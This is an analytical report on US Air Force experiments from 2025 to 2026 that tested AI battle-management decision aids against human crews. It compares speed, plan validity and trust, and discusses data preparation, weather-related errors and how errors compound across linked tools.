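# AI decision aids in US Air Force command experiments: speed, validity and commanders' trust

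## Battle management and the AI tools tested for it

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in which the US Air Force tests AI decision aids with the crews who direct air battles. It began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Software developers from private companies and the Air Force write tools that recommend actions, weapons or plans. Military crews work through simulated battle problems first without the tools and then with them. A larger version, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), linked several tools in May 2026. The tools have worked many times faster than the crews, and the best tools also had a larger share of plans that were workable. It is still unclear when an officer should accept such advice and which decisions a person must make.

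The experiments belong to what the military calls command and control: the work of directing forces, which means gathering information, deciding, and giving orders.

### Battle managers and commanders

A battle manager is the officer or enlisted operator who matches aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during a fight. The work starts with a tasking, which is a message with a request, such as to identify a ship, stop a missile battery or refuel fighters. The battle manager has to find something that can do the job, check that the rules allow it, and arrange whatever else the job needs.

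The harder taskings require much more than one aircraft with one bomb. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager at the July 2025 sprint, gave the example of combining a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. He called putting these together "a very slow process". Battle managers must also consider the weather, danger to civilians, the nature of the target and the location of friendly forces, while other taskings keep arriving.

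Many of the useful weapons also belong to other services. The sprint's simulations included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force crews seldom handle. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, automatically comes to mind when a task needs sensors, though a satellite might do the work without endangering the aircraft. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to fully use other services' systems.

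In the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024), Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who then led the Air Force team behind the programme, described a hypothetical conflict in the Pacific with American forces spread over 69 locations. He guessed that planning and battle management alone would require anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of decisions in the first 12 hours. Nobody has measured the number, but the upper guess explains why the Air Force wants software to take on part of the work.

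A battle manager prepares actions for a commander, who has the legal authority to approve them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the public affairs writer Deb Henley quotes Col. John Ohlund, who later held Clayton's post. Ohlund said that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber action but, like any good staff officer, must "package the options for the general". This division is less sharp in practice, since battle managers act on a commander's standing guidance and settle many small matters themselves.

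In the sprints, battle managers sat at the tools and could question a recommendation, ask the developer behind them about it, or reject it. A general who receives the finished list of options can do much less of this and has to judge the software and the staff together. Battle managers' growing confidence in a tool is therefore only indirect evidence of whether the commanders who would answer for the outcome would trust it.

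### The Transformational Model

Each tool in the sprints addresses one narrow decision, and the list of decisions comes from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. The model dates back to January 2022, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, asked Clayton's team for specific, measurable improvements to command and control. The team soon found that the services disagreed about what command and control was.

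Analysts who watched Air Force headquarters in the Pacific and Europe could describe how those staffs worked but could not tell whether they worked well, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*. Col. Jonathan Zall, who led the model's development, therefore set out to describe the decisions any force must make, regardless of who makes them or what equipment they use. The team used model-based systems engineering, which breaks a complicated activity into functions and states exactly what information each one takes in and produces.

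The resulting model divides command and control into 52 decision functions, which Air Force documents call "subfunctions", in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (summer 2025). Thirteen of the 52 belong to battle management. The model has grown over time, so older descriptions differ. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), which asked companies to comment on a draft, has only three areas, without battle analysis.

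Why thirteen? The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the notice that invited companies to the first sprint, derives them from five assumptions about war:

- no two things are ever in the same state at the same time
- forces are unevenly spread
- the situation changes
- information is incomplete and uncertain
- missions are difficult and resources are short

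According to the notice, the thirteen functions cover everything a battle manager must decide wherever these five premises hold. That is a broad claim to base on premises that fit almost any war, and it is hard to see why they should yield thirteen functions rather than ten or twenty. Zall was more modest when he described the model to DefenseScoop as a theory that gives the team something to test.

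Much like a specification, the model sets the inputs and outputs of a tool for a given decision and leaves developers to choose the method. It is not an AI system, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described it as one. Clayton presented every function as an opportunity for a separate piece of software, and the Air Force hopes to buy these pieces individually and replace each when a better one appears.

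### One tasking through three decisions

The three sprints of 2025 each covered a different battle management function, and MASH then combined all three. An invented case shows how the functions fit together. At 14:00 a satellite detects an enemy mobile missile launcher beside a coastal road, 300 metres from a clinic. A transport aircraft will come within the launcher's range at 15:10, and the crew's task is to deal with the launcher before then.

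The first function, "perceive actionable entity", works out which actions towards an entity are possible, permissible and desirable. The entity need not be a target. The Air Force's definition also covers rescue, refuelling and resupply, and an official told Breaking Defense that an entity can be a friendly, neutral or unidentified unit, a relationship or an event. Here the inputs are the report on the launcher, the commander's aims and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may use weapons. The crew could watch the launcher, jam its radar or destroy it. Watching is possible and permissible but wouldn't help the transport. Destroying the launcher is desirable, but the crew can't use large warheads because of the clinic.

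What comes out is a list of what the Air Force calls "battle effects". A battle effect is a change in the state of some entity, with the limits that apply and the time window in which the change is useful. In this case the list has two entries:

- launcher's radar jammed, 15:00 to 15:20, no special limits
- launcher destroyed, before 15:00, small warheads only

The function should also flag conflicts between aims. For example, intelligence officers may want to keep listening to the launcher's radio, which the second entry would make impossible.

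"Match effectors" comes next. An effector is any unit, aircraft, ship or weapon system that could bring about the effect, and the function ranks the candidates. The Air Force's solicitation for the second sprint, available through BidNet Direct, asks which effectors "can and may" achieve the effect, and the two verbs make separate tests. For the second entry, the candidates might look like this:

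| Candidate | Can it? | May it? | Earliest strike | Risk to crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter pair A, small guided bombs | Yes | Yes | 14:35 | High |
| Fighter pair B, same bombs | Yes | Yes | 14:45 | High |
| Bomber, long-range missiles with small warheads | Yes | Yes | 14:55 | Low |
| Destroyer, large cruise missile | Yes | No, because of the clinic | 14:40 | None |
| Army rocket battery | No, out of range | Yes | None | None |

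The last two candidates are eliminated. Pair A ranks above pair B because it arrives sooner at the same risk. The bomber is slower than both but safer, and the table doesn't show whether saving ten or twenty minutes matters more than the crews' safety. The official output is therefore a "partially ordered" set, in which some candidates rank above others and some have no ranking relative to each other. If a tool lists all three from first to third, it has already applied a trade-off between time and safety for the user. That trade-off may come from the commander's stated priorities or from a number a programmer picked.

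The third function, "generate battle courses of action", starts from one of these matches and builds the rest of the plan. A course of action sets out which forces do what, when and by which route. The solicitation for the third sprint, also on BidNet Direct, opens by repeating the definition of match effectors, apparently a copying error, but then gives the proper one. The function finds the other effects that the main one depends on and links them in a web of events, up to the point where every participant has somewhere to go afterwards. For fighter pair A, the web might run as follows:

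- 14:28: a drone confirms that the launcher has not moved; if it has, the fighters hold
- 14:31: a jamming aircraft starts to blind the launcher's radar
- 14:35: the fighters strike from the north
- 14:40: the drone checks the result
- 14:50: the fighters refuel from a tanker
- 15:30: they land at a second airfield, because a storm has closed their own

A southern approach would need a different jammer and tanker, and the bomber would need a different plan. Ohlund used a similar example in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, of a bomber that can attack from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. The number of plans grows quickly. The solicitation suggests showing them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join many points, because the software will probably produce more plans than people can work through by hand.

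The battle manager then checks the plans, corrects them and offers the commander a choice. An error in one step can affect the later ones. If the first step misses the clinic, the destroyer's cruise missile is included in the ranking, and the third step may build a fast and well-supported plan for a strike the rules forbid.

The solicitation for the July 2026 sprint, as summarised by G2Xchange, moved beyond these three functions to a fourth, "posture and sustain assets", with tasks such as finding gaps and assessing the enemy's counter-moves.

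### Who runs the sprints

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team leads the work. The team, which Clayton once led and Ohlund now directs, belongs to Air Force Futures, the headquarters office that plans the future force (Brown, *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*). The team wrote the Transformational Model, so it is testing its own theory, and most of the published results come from its officers.

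The 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center – Nellis, provides the site, writes the battle scenarios and enters its own team of military programmers alongside the companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory is the main scientific partner. Its 711th Human Performance Wing studies how the operators work with the software.

The sprints take place at an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, away from the squadron's base. Henley (2025) notes in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that unclassified scenarios make it easier for companies to participate, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* adds that they let foreign partners join in. Canadian crews took part from the first sprint. The simulation is somewhat less realistic, however, because it cannot include the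 secret performance figures of real American or enemy weapons.

The Air Force intends the tools for its part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, weapons and command systems of all the services and their allies in one network. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes what the Air Force means by human-machine teaming: AI handles the heavy data processing so that human operators can decide faster and better.

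### Speed, validity, trust and reliance

Speed can be measured from the arrival of a tasking to the moment the software produces its recommendations, or to the moment the battle manager has read them and chosen. A tool that lists 300 options in ten seconds does very well on the first measure but may not shorten the second at all. Both times are compared with the human baseline, the performance of crews working without AI tools.

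Validity, which the Air Force calls "viability and tactical validity", is the share of recommended plans that assessors judge workable and tactically sound. It does not account for plans the tool never proposed. If nine of a tool's ten plans are sound, its validity is 90 percent, even if it missed the best plan available.

Trust is the belief that a tool's advice is good, and reliance is acting on that advice. Either can occur without the other. A battle manager with four more taskings waiting may doubt the software and take its first option anyway, while another may trust it and still work out every answer by hand. An air force should want calibrated trust, which is high where the tool is right and low where it is wrong.

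The U.S. Air Force notice for the first sprint listed what the organisers wanted to learn: how many decision opportunities the crew and its software caught or missed, how fast they decided, how many errors they made, and how confident the operator was in the solution. The solicitations for the next two sprints repeated the list. Confidence is a measure of trust, but the list does not include how often an operator followed a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one.

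## Human crews and AI tools compared in the three 2025 sprints

In the first two sprints of 2025, the software made about as many errors as the crews did. In the last one, the best tool's plans were sound twice as often as the crews' plans. The Air Force changed the decision, the scenario and the published measures each time, so the three results don't show whether the tools improved between sprints.

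### How a sprint runs

In the first run, the crew works without AI tools, using whatever software it has at its home station, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. This run gives the Air Force its human baseline and lets the developers see the work up close. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, director of operations of the 805th Combat Training Squadron, said that vendors used to pitch battle management software without any input from a battle manager, and that their products fell short of what the Air Force needed. At the sprints, developers asked airmen to explain the code names in a chat log or the traffic on a headset, and some asked what each crew member does.

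The developers write their software during the two weeks and repeatedly test it in practice scenarios that resemble the baseline run, with small changes and surprises to test how the code handles them. Operators comment throughout. This helps the developers a great deal, but it presumably also leaves the crews better practised by the final run than at the start.

Afterwards the squadron analyses the results and passes them to the Cross-Functional Team, which hopes to turn them into requirements for software the Air Force can buy. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, the squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that the aim was to show senior leaders objectively that "the process was better", not to rank vendors. That may be why the published figures describe either the tools in general or the best one. Schultz distinguished an experiment from a test, which people enter expecting to pass.

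The format grew out of a trial in the same Las Vegas building from 9 to 13 September 2024. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, eight companies and a military team spent three days refining their software for generating courses of action, and battle managers spent two days examining it. The Air Force returned to this function a year later in DASH 3.

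The assessors in 2024 looked at speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, and at whether the software could measure the usefulness, cost and risk of an option. Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the Cross-Functional Team, said completeness meant whether the software had considered every available effector and kept all the good options under consideration. He said that the early results "certainly exceeded human ability" but that the data did not yet support a final claim. The published results of the 2025 sprints include no figure for completeness, which is not covered by validity.

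### DASH 1: possible actions

The first full sprint, in April 2025, dealt with "perceive actionable entity", the first step in the missile launcher case. Four companies and a team of coders from the 805th took part. Henley reports that the battle managers came from the Royal Canadian Air Force and from American active-duty and reserve units, but does not say how many there were.

The organisers specified only the software's required output, a list of battle effects. Developers could choose the method and the interface design. The operators needed little training to use the tools, and their comments on the interface led to improvements during the sprint.

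In the final comparison the battle managers faced a scenario similar to the baseline but not identical. New problems keep a crew from simply remembering its earlier answers, although they leave open whether the two sets were equally hard. Cannon gave four results from what he called an "initial analysis":

- the average decision time of crews working with the tools was one seventh of the baseline
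- the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the crews alone
- the software generated three times as many valid battle effects
- errors in the software's answers were "on par with human error"

Only the decision time measures people and software working together, since the counts of dilemmas and battle effects cover what the software produced. Breaking Defense reported that the tools had doubled the number of dilemmas the humans could address, which is a stronger claim than Cannon's.

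Suppose a crew faces three dilemmas at once: the missile launcher by the coastal road, a fighter short of fuel and an unidentified ship. It may deal with only the launcher before the time windows close. Software that returns an answer to all three has responded to three times as many dilemmas, even if nobody has read two of the answers. The extra answers are still useful, because a battle manager can check a proposed tanker for the fighter more quickly than find one. But the crew has to do that checking, which the count of dilemmas leaves out.

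The Air Force did not publish human or machine error rates for DASH 1, or any decision times in minutes. Cannon thought the result "not bad for a week's worth of coding", and that seems fair, since the developers started with a written description of the decision and a chance to watch people make it, and ended with software that crews could use.

### DASH 2: weapons for targets

The second sprint, in July and August 2025, covered "match effectors", which means ranking candidates for a task. Six companies and a military team took part. DefenseScoop watched some of it and agreed, at the Air Force's request, not to name the companies.

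Schultz described the scenario as a generic red-against-blue contest in which friendly aircraft fly to the enemy side, drop a bomb or shoot something down, and leave. The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations. Developers often sat next to the battle managers, and some ran through the simulation themselves while airmen told them what to consider.

Senior Airman Besner Carranza, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop how one tool worked. When a tasking appeared in the crew's system, the software copied it, looked for suitable effectors in the area and ranked them, often giving reasons. Carranza said the process took about ten minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the tools, which mattered because so many taskings arrived at once.

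Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures that Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Cross-Functional Team, gave reporters at an Air & Space Forces Association conference in September 2025. He said that staff working in the usual way produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds".

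Claude and the reporters called these options courses of action, but the function in DASH 2 was narrower. Its output was closer to a weapon paired with a target than to a full plan with routes, tankers and a place to land.

Ohlund, who had replaced Cannon as the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the tools made recommendations sixteen times faster than the crews and produced thirty times as many solutions. These multiples don't match Claude's figures or Carranza's ten minutes, and the published accounts don't explain what each person was timing.

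Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in a one-hour experiment, Ohlund said, or about 300 per problem. The kind of strike that Capt. Steven Mohan described has four parts, so four candidates for each part would give 256 combinations. Many of the 6,000 solutions were therefore probably near copies, with a different jammer or data link. No battle manager could read 300 solutions for each tasking, so their value depends on how the software ranks them. Ohlund said that it ordered its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

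Ohlund described the software's error rate as "commensurate with human error", but again gave neither rate. The only validity figure from DASH 2 is for a single vendor, whose recommendations were viable and valid about 70 percent of the time. Ohlund said one fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

The "would have" is important because Ohlund did not report a run with the corrected code. Still, the claim is plausible, because software repeats its mistakes. If one correction raised a tool with 6,000 recommendations from 70 to 90 percent, about 1,200 of them had failed for the same reason. A crew's errors are likely to be more varied. One person might forget a fuel limit, and another might misread a range. A repeated error is easier to fix once somebody has found it, but until then it can affect every tasking of the same kind, and the second or third option on the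 list may have the same fault.

Some of the problems came from the data. Mohan told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or did not recognise a particular message, and took this as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. The companies struggled to convert the various sources to a common format. One team suggested that the government release sample data when it first asks for proposals, so that developers can learn the formats before the sprint.

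### Infrared weapons under cloud

Claude gave reporters one example of a bad recommendation, described in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The package matches a weapon to a target but leaves out that the weapon has an infrared sensor and the weather is cloudy.

An infrared-guided weapon finds its target by the heat the target gives off. Water droplets in a cloud absorb and scatter infrared light, so a sensor above thick cloud can't detect a vehicle below it. Cloud can therefore make the weapon useless even when it is in range, in working order and powerful enough.

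The invented missile launcher case shows how this can go unnoticed. Fighter pair A ranked first because it could strike at 14:35 with small bombs that would spare the clinic. Suppose that its bombs home in on heat and that low cloud covers the coast. Pair A still looks best on range, warhead, timing and risk, because the list has no column for cloud. Pair B carries the same bombs, so it is no use either. The bomber is the slowest of the three, but if its missiles steer by satellite, it is the only one that can do the job.

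A battle manager who knows the weapon and has just seen the forecast would notice this at once, but someone who seldom handles that weapon and has several taskings waiting might well miss it. Claude told Breaking Defense that the errors in DASH 2 were of this subtle kind. The reporter added that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. An obvious error, such as proposing to send tanks on an air mission, would do less harm because everybody would reject it.

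Claude and Finney gave different explanations for the fault. Claude said that developers have to make sure an algorithm includes all the right factors, and that a two-week sprint is too short to build in "all the checks and balances". A system for real use would take longer to develop. Finney, speaking to DefenseScoop in July about wrong answers in the sprints, said that the Air Force had not supplied variables for weather. Unlike people, who consider the weather without being told to, software does so only if somebody has provided for it.

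If Finney's explanation is right, the organisers were partly responsible, because even a perfect algorithm would have recommended the infrared weapon if the weather was missing from its data. "Hallucination", the word in The War Zone's headline, would also be the wrong name for the problem. A language model hallucinates when it makes something up, but in Claude's example the weapon and the target both exist and the match is reasonable on the information given.

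Claude's account was less enthusiastic than the official one. The U.S. Air Force published *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025) on 19 September, a few days before the conference. In Henley's full text, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Col. Jonathan Zall says DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", and Ohlund looks forward to commanders carrying out several attacks at once. Claude told reporters that the extra options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

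The two accounts are consistent on the facts. Henley also reports the tool with 70 percent validity, and software can match human accuracy and still produce many bad options if humans do too. The headline is harder to defend because it claims a boost in accuracy, while the article describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* repeats both the headline's claim and the article's conflicting text.

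Henley mentions that the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but gives no numbers. Those data would be more useful than another speed comparison because they might show whether 300 options per problem reduced or increased a battle manager's workload.

### DASH 3: whole plans

The third sprint took place in September 2025 and covered the last of the three functions, "generate battle courses of action". The photographs that accompany Henley's official account date from 24 September, and Claude said at the conference that month that the sprint had begun, although SIGNAL Media places it in December.

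Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that his team and the Air Force Research Laboratory had read many proposals and picked the companies that best understood the problem. Six companies and a military team took part. The companies attended several teaching sessions on the Transformational Model, where they learned the requirements and the outputs the organisers expected, but they decided for themselves how to get from one to the other.

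The organisers rotated operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom through the experiment. The group included officers and enlisted personnel with widely varying experience. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* mentions an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience of electronic warfare (the use of jamming and other signals against an enemy's radars and radios).

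Some of the problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding somewhere to land aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Others were much less familiar, such as gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. This function is harder than choosing a weapon. To protect the ship, for example, someone has to work out what threatens it, which forces can reach it, how long they can stay and who will relieve them, and the answer to one question may invalidate the answer to another.

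Henley reports that the tools generated plans in less than a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time limits, routes and which aircraft should go together. The crews typically took about 19 minutes. Assessors judged 48 percent of the crews' options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent of the best tool's. Ohlund described the machine recommendations as "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, a smaller gain than these times suggest.

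This is the strongest result of the three sprints because it is the only one with a validity figure for both the human crews and the AI. However, it covers only one of seven tools, and the Air Force did not publish how the others did. The 48 percent also suggests that "on par with human error" may have been a low standard in the earlier sprints, at least if their problems were similarly hard.

### Why the crews did badly and one tool did well

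Ohlund was careful about the comparison in a follow-up interview with Breaking Defense, and his reasons are at least as informative as the percentages.

The organisers deliberately took the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and gave them one hour for unfamiliar problems that involved several services and domains. Most of the participants had trained for air operations. They also lacked the real performance data they were used to, so a missile range that an experienced battle manager remembered could be slightly wrong in the sprint.

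The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress. Ohlund wanted a realistic setting in which people had to come up with a plan immediately rather than wait for the next problem. The crews and the software had the same time limit, but the pressure could make only the crews forget things.

People and tools received the same briefing, probably about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including the probability that each would defeat a given target. According to Breaking Defense, the humans were often overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it when they needed it, whereas Ohlund said the computer "does not forget."

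Breaking Defense points out that the tools were also new to the material and had no experience of joint operations, so it would be wrong to call the contest rigged. The conditions were also realistic, because crews in a large war would have to use ships, satellites and jammers they hardly know, with little time to read up on them. But the result applies only to those conditions. A crew planning an ordinary airstrike with its own aircraft and usual data might do much better than 48 percent. The Air Force could check this from its records, since the sprint included both ordinary and obscure problems, but it has not published separate results for each.

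Ohlund's last reason is that the winning company, which produced the 97 percent result, had thoroughly prepared the briefing material before its software used it. According to Ohlund, the company "had normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the narratives.

Normalising data means putting it into one consistent form. One spreadsheet might list a missile's range in nautical miles and another in kilometres. A jammer might be listed by its official designation in one place and its nickname in another, so a program counts it twice. The commander's intent comes as ordinary prose, such as "keep the port usable", which may have to be converted for the software into a rule that excludes strikes on the cranes and fuel tanks. These examples are invented, but such mistakes can ruin a plan even when the planning algorithm works correctly.

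The companies in DASH 2 had complained about this problem. At least one had solved it by DASH 3, and its success may have owed as much to preparing the data as to the planning software. The published time of under a minute is for generating a plan and doesn't appear to include the time the company spent on the data. Nobody has said how many hours that took. In a real operation, missile stocks, available aircraft and the commander's guidance would change daily, so somebody would have to keep the data in order or the 97 percent figure would probably fall.

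A fairer test of the software's planning ability might give the human crews the same cleaned-up data in searchable form. Part of the crews' trouble was remembering 20 pages of new material, and a good reference table might have fixed some of that without any AI. The sprint had no group of crews with searchable data, so its results can't separate the benefit of a planning algorithm from the benefit of having the facts readily available.

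Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a starting point that the crew could improve.

### Weather and hallucinations in DASH 3

The infrared weapons of DASH 2 raise the question of whether the DASH 3 tools could deal with weather. Accounts differ on how much the organisers tried to find out. Finney told SIGNAL Media that the experiment had to include weather, because aircraft spread over long distances in the Pacific meet many different weather patterns. Ohlund told Henley that weather "wasn't a primary focus".

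The way the exercise was set up explains some of the difference. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people added it by hand through "white carding", in which exercise staff tell participants that something has happened and everyone proceeds as if it had. For example, staff might announce that a storm has closed an airfield, and the crew then has to send the returning aircraft elsewhere.

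Henley's examples of these events, airfield closures and delays, are simple to state and to enter into a planning tool: the runway is unavailable until 17:00, or the tanker will be 20 minutes late. Cloud that blinds one type of sensor but not another is harder to handle, because the software has to connect the weather at the target with how each weapon finds that target. The published results do not show that any tool in DASH 3 could do this. The fault Claude described may therefore remain despite the 97 percent figure, since the DASH 3 problems may seldom have triggered it.

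The organisers also watched for hallucinations, which Henley defines broadly as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. These are a particular risk with large language models, and the development teams had designed their tools to reduce it. Breaking Defense notes that a well-tested way to do this is to give a model a defined set of data that people have checked and tell it to base its answers on that data. The briefing package made this possible.

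"Our team didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment," Ohlund said. Under Henley's definition, that is hard to reconcile with the validity figures, because even the best tool had 3 percent of its plans judged unsound, and an unsound plan is surely an incorrect output. Ohlund probably meant something narrower, such as an invented aircraft or base, which would exclude errors like a plan that runs out of fuel. Ohlund also warned that language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms could still hallucinate.

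### The three sprints side by side

The figures below come from programme officers, participants and the Air Force's press office. The officers described most of the figures as initial results. "Not published" marks information missing from the public accounts, including some measures that the organisers had planned to collect.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | April 2025 | July to August 2025 | September 2025 |
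| Decision function | Perceive actionable entity | Match effectors | Generate battle courses of action |
| Teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American; allied crews not stated | American, Canadian and British |
| Number of operators | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Time, crews alone | Not published | About 16 minutes for three options (Claude); about 10 minutes for the process (Carranza) | About 19 minutes |
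| Time, tools alone | Not published | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under 1 minute |
| Time, crews with tools | One seventh of the baseline; minutes not published | "Much faster"; no figure published | Not published |
| Quantity | Over twice as many dilemmas answered, three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options; over 6,000 each from two vendors | Not published |
| Validity, crews alone | Not published | Not published | 48% |
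| Validity, tools alone | Not published; errors "on par" with human ones | About 70% for one tool; others not published | 97% for the best tool; others not published |
| Validity, crews with tools | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Completeness of the options | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected | Not published | Not published | Not published |

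## Linked AI tools and joint crews in the 2026 experiments

In 2025 the Air Force tested AI tools on one decision at a time. In May 2026 it linked tools for three decisions into one workflow, and in July it ran a sprint in which a member of the Space Force led the crew. It has published much less about the 2026 results than about those from 2025, with only one officer's estimate of the time saved in May and no measurements from July.

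### Three tools in one workflow

MASH took place in the same Las Vegas building as the earlier sprints and was scheduled for 4 to 15 May, according to HigherGov's *Call 01 MASH* (2026). Six companies and the 805th's own programmers built tools for the three functions in the missile launcher case. Each simulation combined three tools, one per function, each from a different team, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

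According to Henley, the matching tool ranks effectors for each effect on the first tool's list in turn. The planning tool then takes the best pair of effect and effector, adds the supporting forces it needs, and moves on to the next pair. The number of options grows at each step, so two possible effects on the launcher, with three effectors for each and two plans per pair, would give the crew twelve plans for a single tasking.

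MASH was also the squadron's first experiment in which members of another American service took an active part. Several Guardians, as Space Force members are called, worked in the crews alongside Air Force battle managers. One of them, 1st Lt. Abby Warner of an electromagnetic warfare squadron, said the Space Force needed the same focus on tempo and on quickly revising plans that the airmen had. Guardians could also fill a gap from 2025, when Air Force crews had to judge satellites and jammers they hardly knew, because someone who works with these systems can tell whether a recommended one would do the job.

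### The orchestrator

Software from different companies rarely fits together without extra work. One tool might store a time window as two clock times and another as a start and a duration. A matching tool might have no field for "small warheads only", so that limit would be lost in the handover and the tool would again list the destroyer's cruise missile as an option.

The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program called the orchestrator to link the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that it lets the companies' products exchange data, ontologies and metadata. An ontology is an agreed description of the kinds of things in the data and how they relate, for example that a destroyer is a ship and carries missiles. Metadata describes the data, such as when a report arrived and who sent it. According to Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026), the laboratory required each tool in the July sprint to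 connect through a REST API, a common way for programs to exchange requests and replies over a network.

The government owns the orchestrator. Kevin McFarland, a project manager at the laboratory, told Henley that this reduces delays in connecting new software and frees the Air Force from depending on one vendor's closed system. The arrangement would also let experimenters swap one tool while keeping the other two fixed, so any large difference in the plans would probably come from the swap. The Air Force has not published such a comparison.

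Operators used a single interface that looked the same whichever company's software was running. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, said this kept the experience consistent and intuitive. Crews don't have to learn three screens, and a good screen can't make a weak algorithm look better. But a shared interface could make it harder for operators to calibrate their trust in each tool. A battle manager who has learned that one company's tool tends to miss cloud can use that knowledge only if the screen shows which tool made the recommendation, and the Air Force has not said whether it did.

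### Five or six taskings in the time of one

The only published measure of MASH's effect is a statement by Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. Sochia said that a week earlier the team had needed "50 minutes to an hour" for one tasking, and that with the tool it completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every 8 to 12 minutes. Sochia also said that in the time of one tasking the tool gives the crew the data and options to complete "five or more additional taskings". This second claim is slightly different, because a crew can have options for a tasking without having finished it.

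The estimate is still useful because it seems to cover people and software working together. By Claude's times for DASH 2, the software alone was 120 times faster than the crews. The estimated five- or sixfold gain is much closer to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1, where crews also used the tools. Crews presumably spend much of the remaining time reading the options, checking them and choosing one.

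Part of the gain could come from practice. During the first attempts, the crew had to get used to the scenario, to weapons from other services and to a team of airmen and Guardians who had not worked together before. A week later all of this was familiar. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tasking took 55 minutes at first and 10 minutes with the tool a week later, an apparent 5.5-fold gain. If practice alone would have cut the time to 30 minutes, the tool made the crew only three times faster. The true effect of practice may be much smaller. A final run without the tools would have measured it, but the Air Force has not reported one.

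The software changed during that week as well. Frost said that the developers quickly acted on the operators' comments and that the second week brought "a remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans submitted. Because people and software improved at the same time, Frost's remark doesn't show how much each contributed.

In July 2026 Ohlund told DefenseScoop that "data analysis is ongoing" and that early trends resembled the faster decisions of the earlier sprints. In an official account dated 30 June, Henley had already declared the Transformational Model validated. MASH supports the narrower claim that separate teams can use the model as a specification and build tools that work together. Testing whether the model divides decisions in the best way would require comparing it with a rival division. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026),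 an overview from the same month, still relied on the validity figures from DASH 3.

### How errors compound

Linking the tools compounds their errors, a problem that the single-decision sprints couldn't reveal. Suppose that each of three tools gives a sound answer in 97 of 100 taskings, that the tools fail independently, and that one error anywhere ruins the plan. Of 100 taskings, about 97 are still sound after the first tool, 94 after the matching tool and 91 after the planning tool (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91). If each tool is right 70 percent of the time, only about 34 taskings end in a sound plan.

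| Validity of each tool | After one tool | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 97% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

So each tool has to be right about 99 percent of the time for the whole chain to be right 97 percent of the time. Longer chains fail more often. If a plan depended on all thirteen battle management functions, and each was right 97 percent of the time, about a third of the plans would fail.

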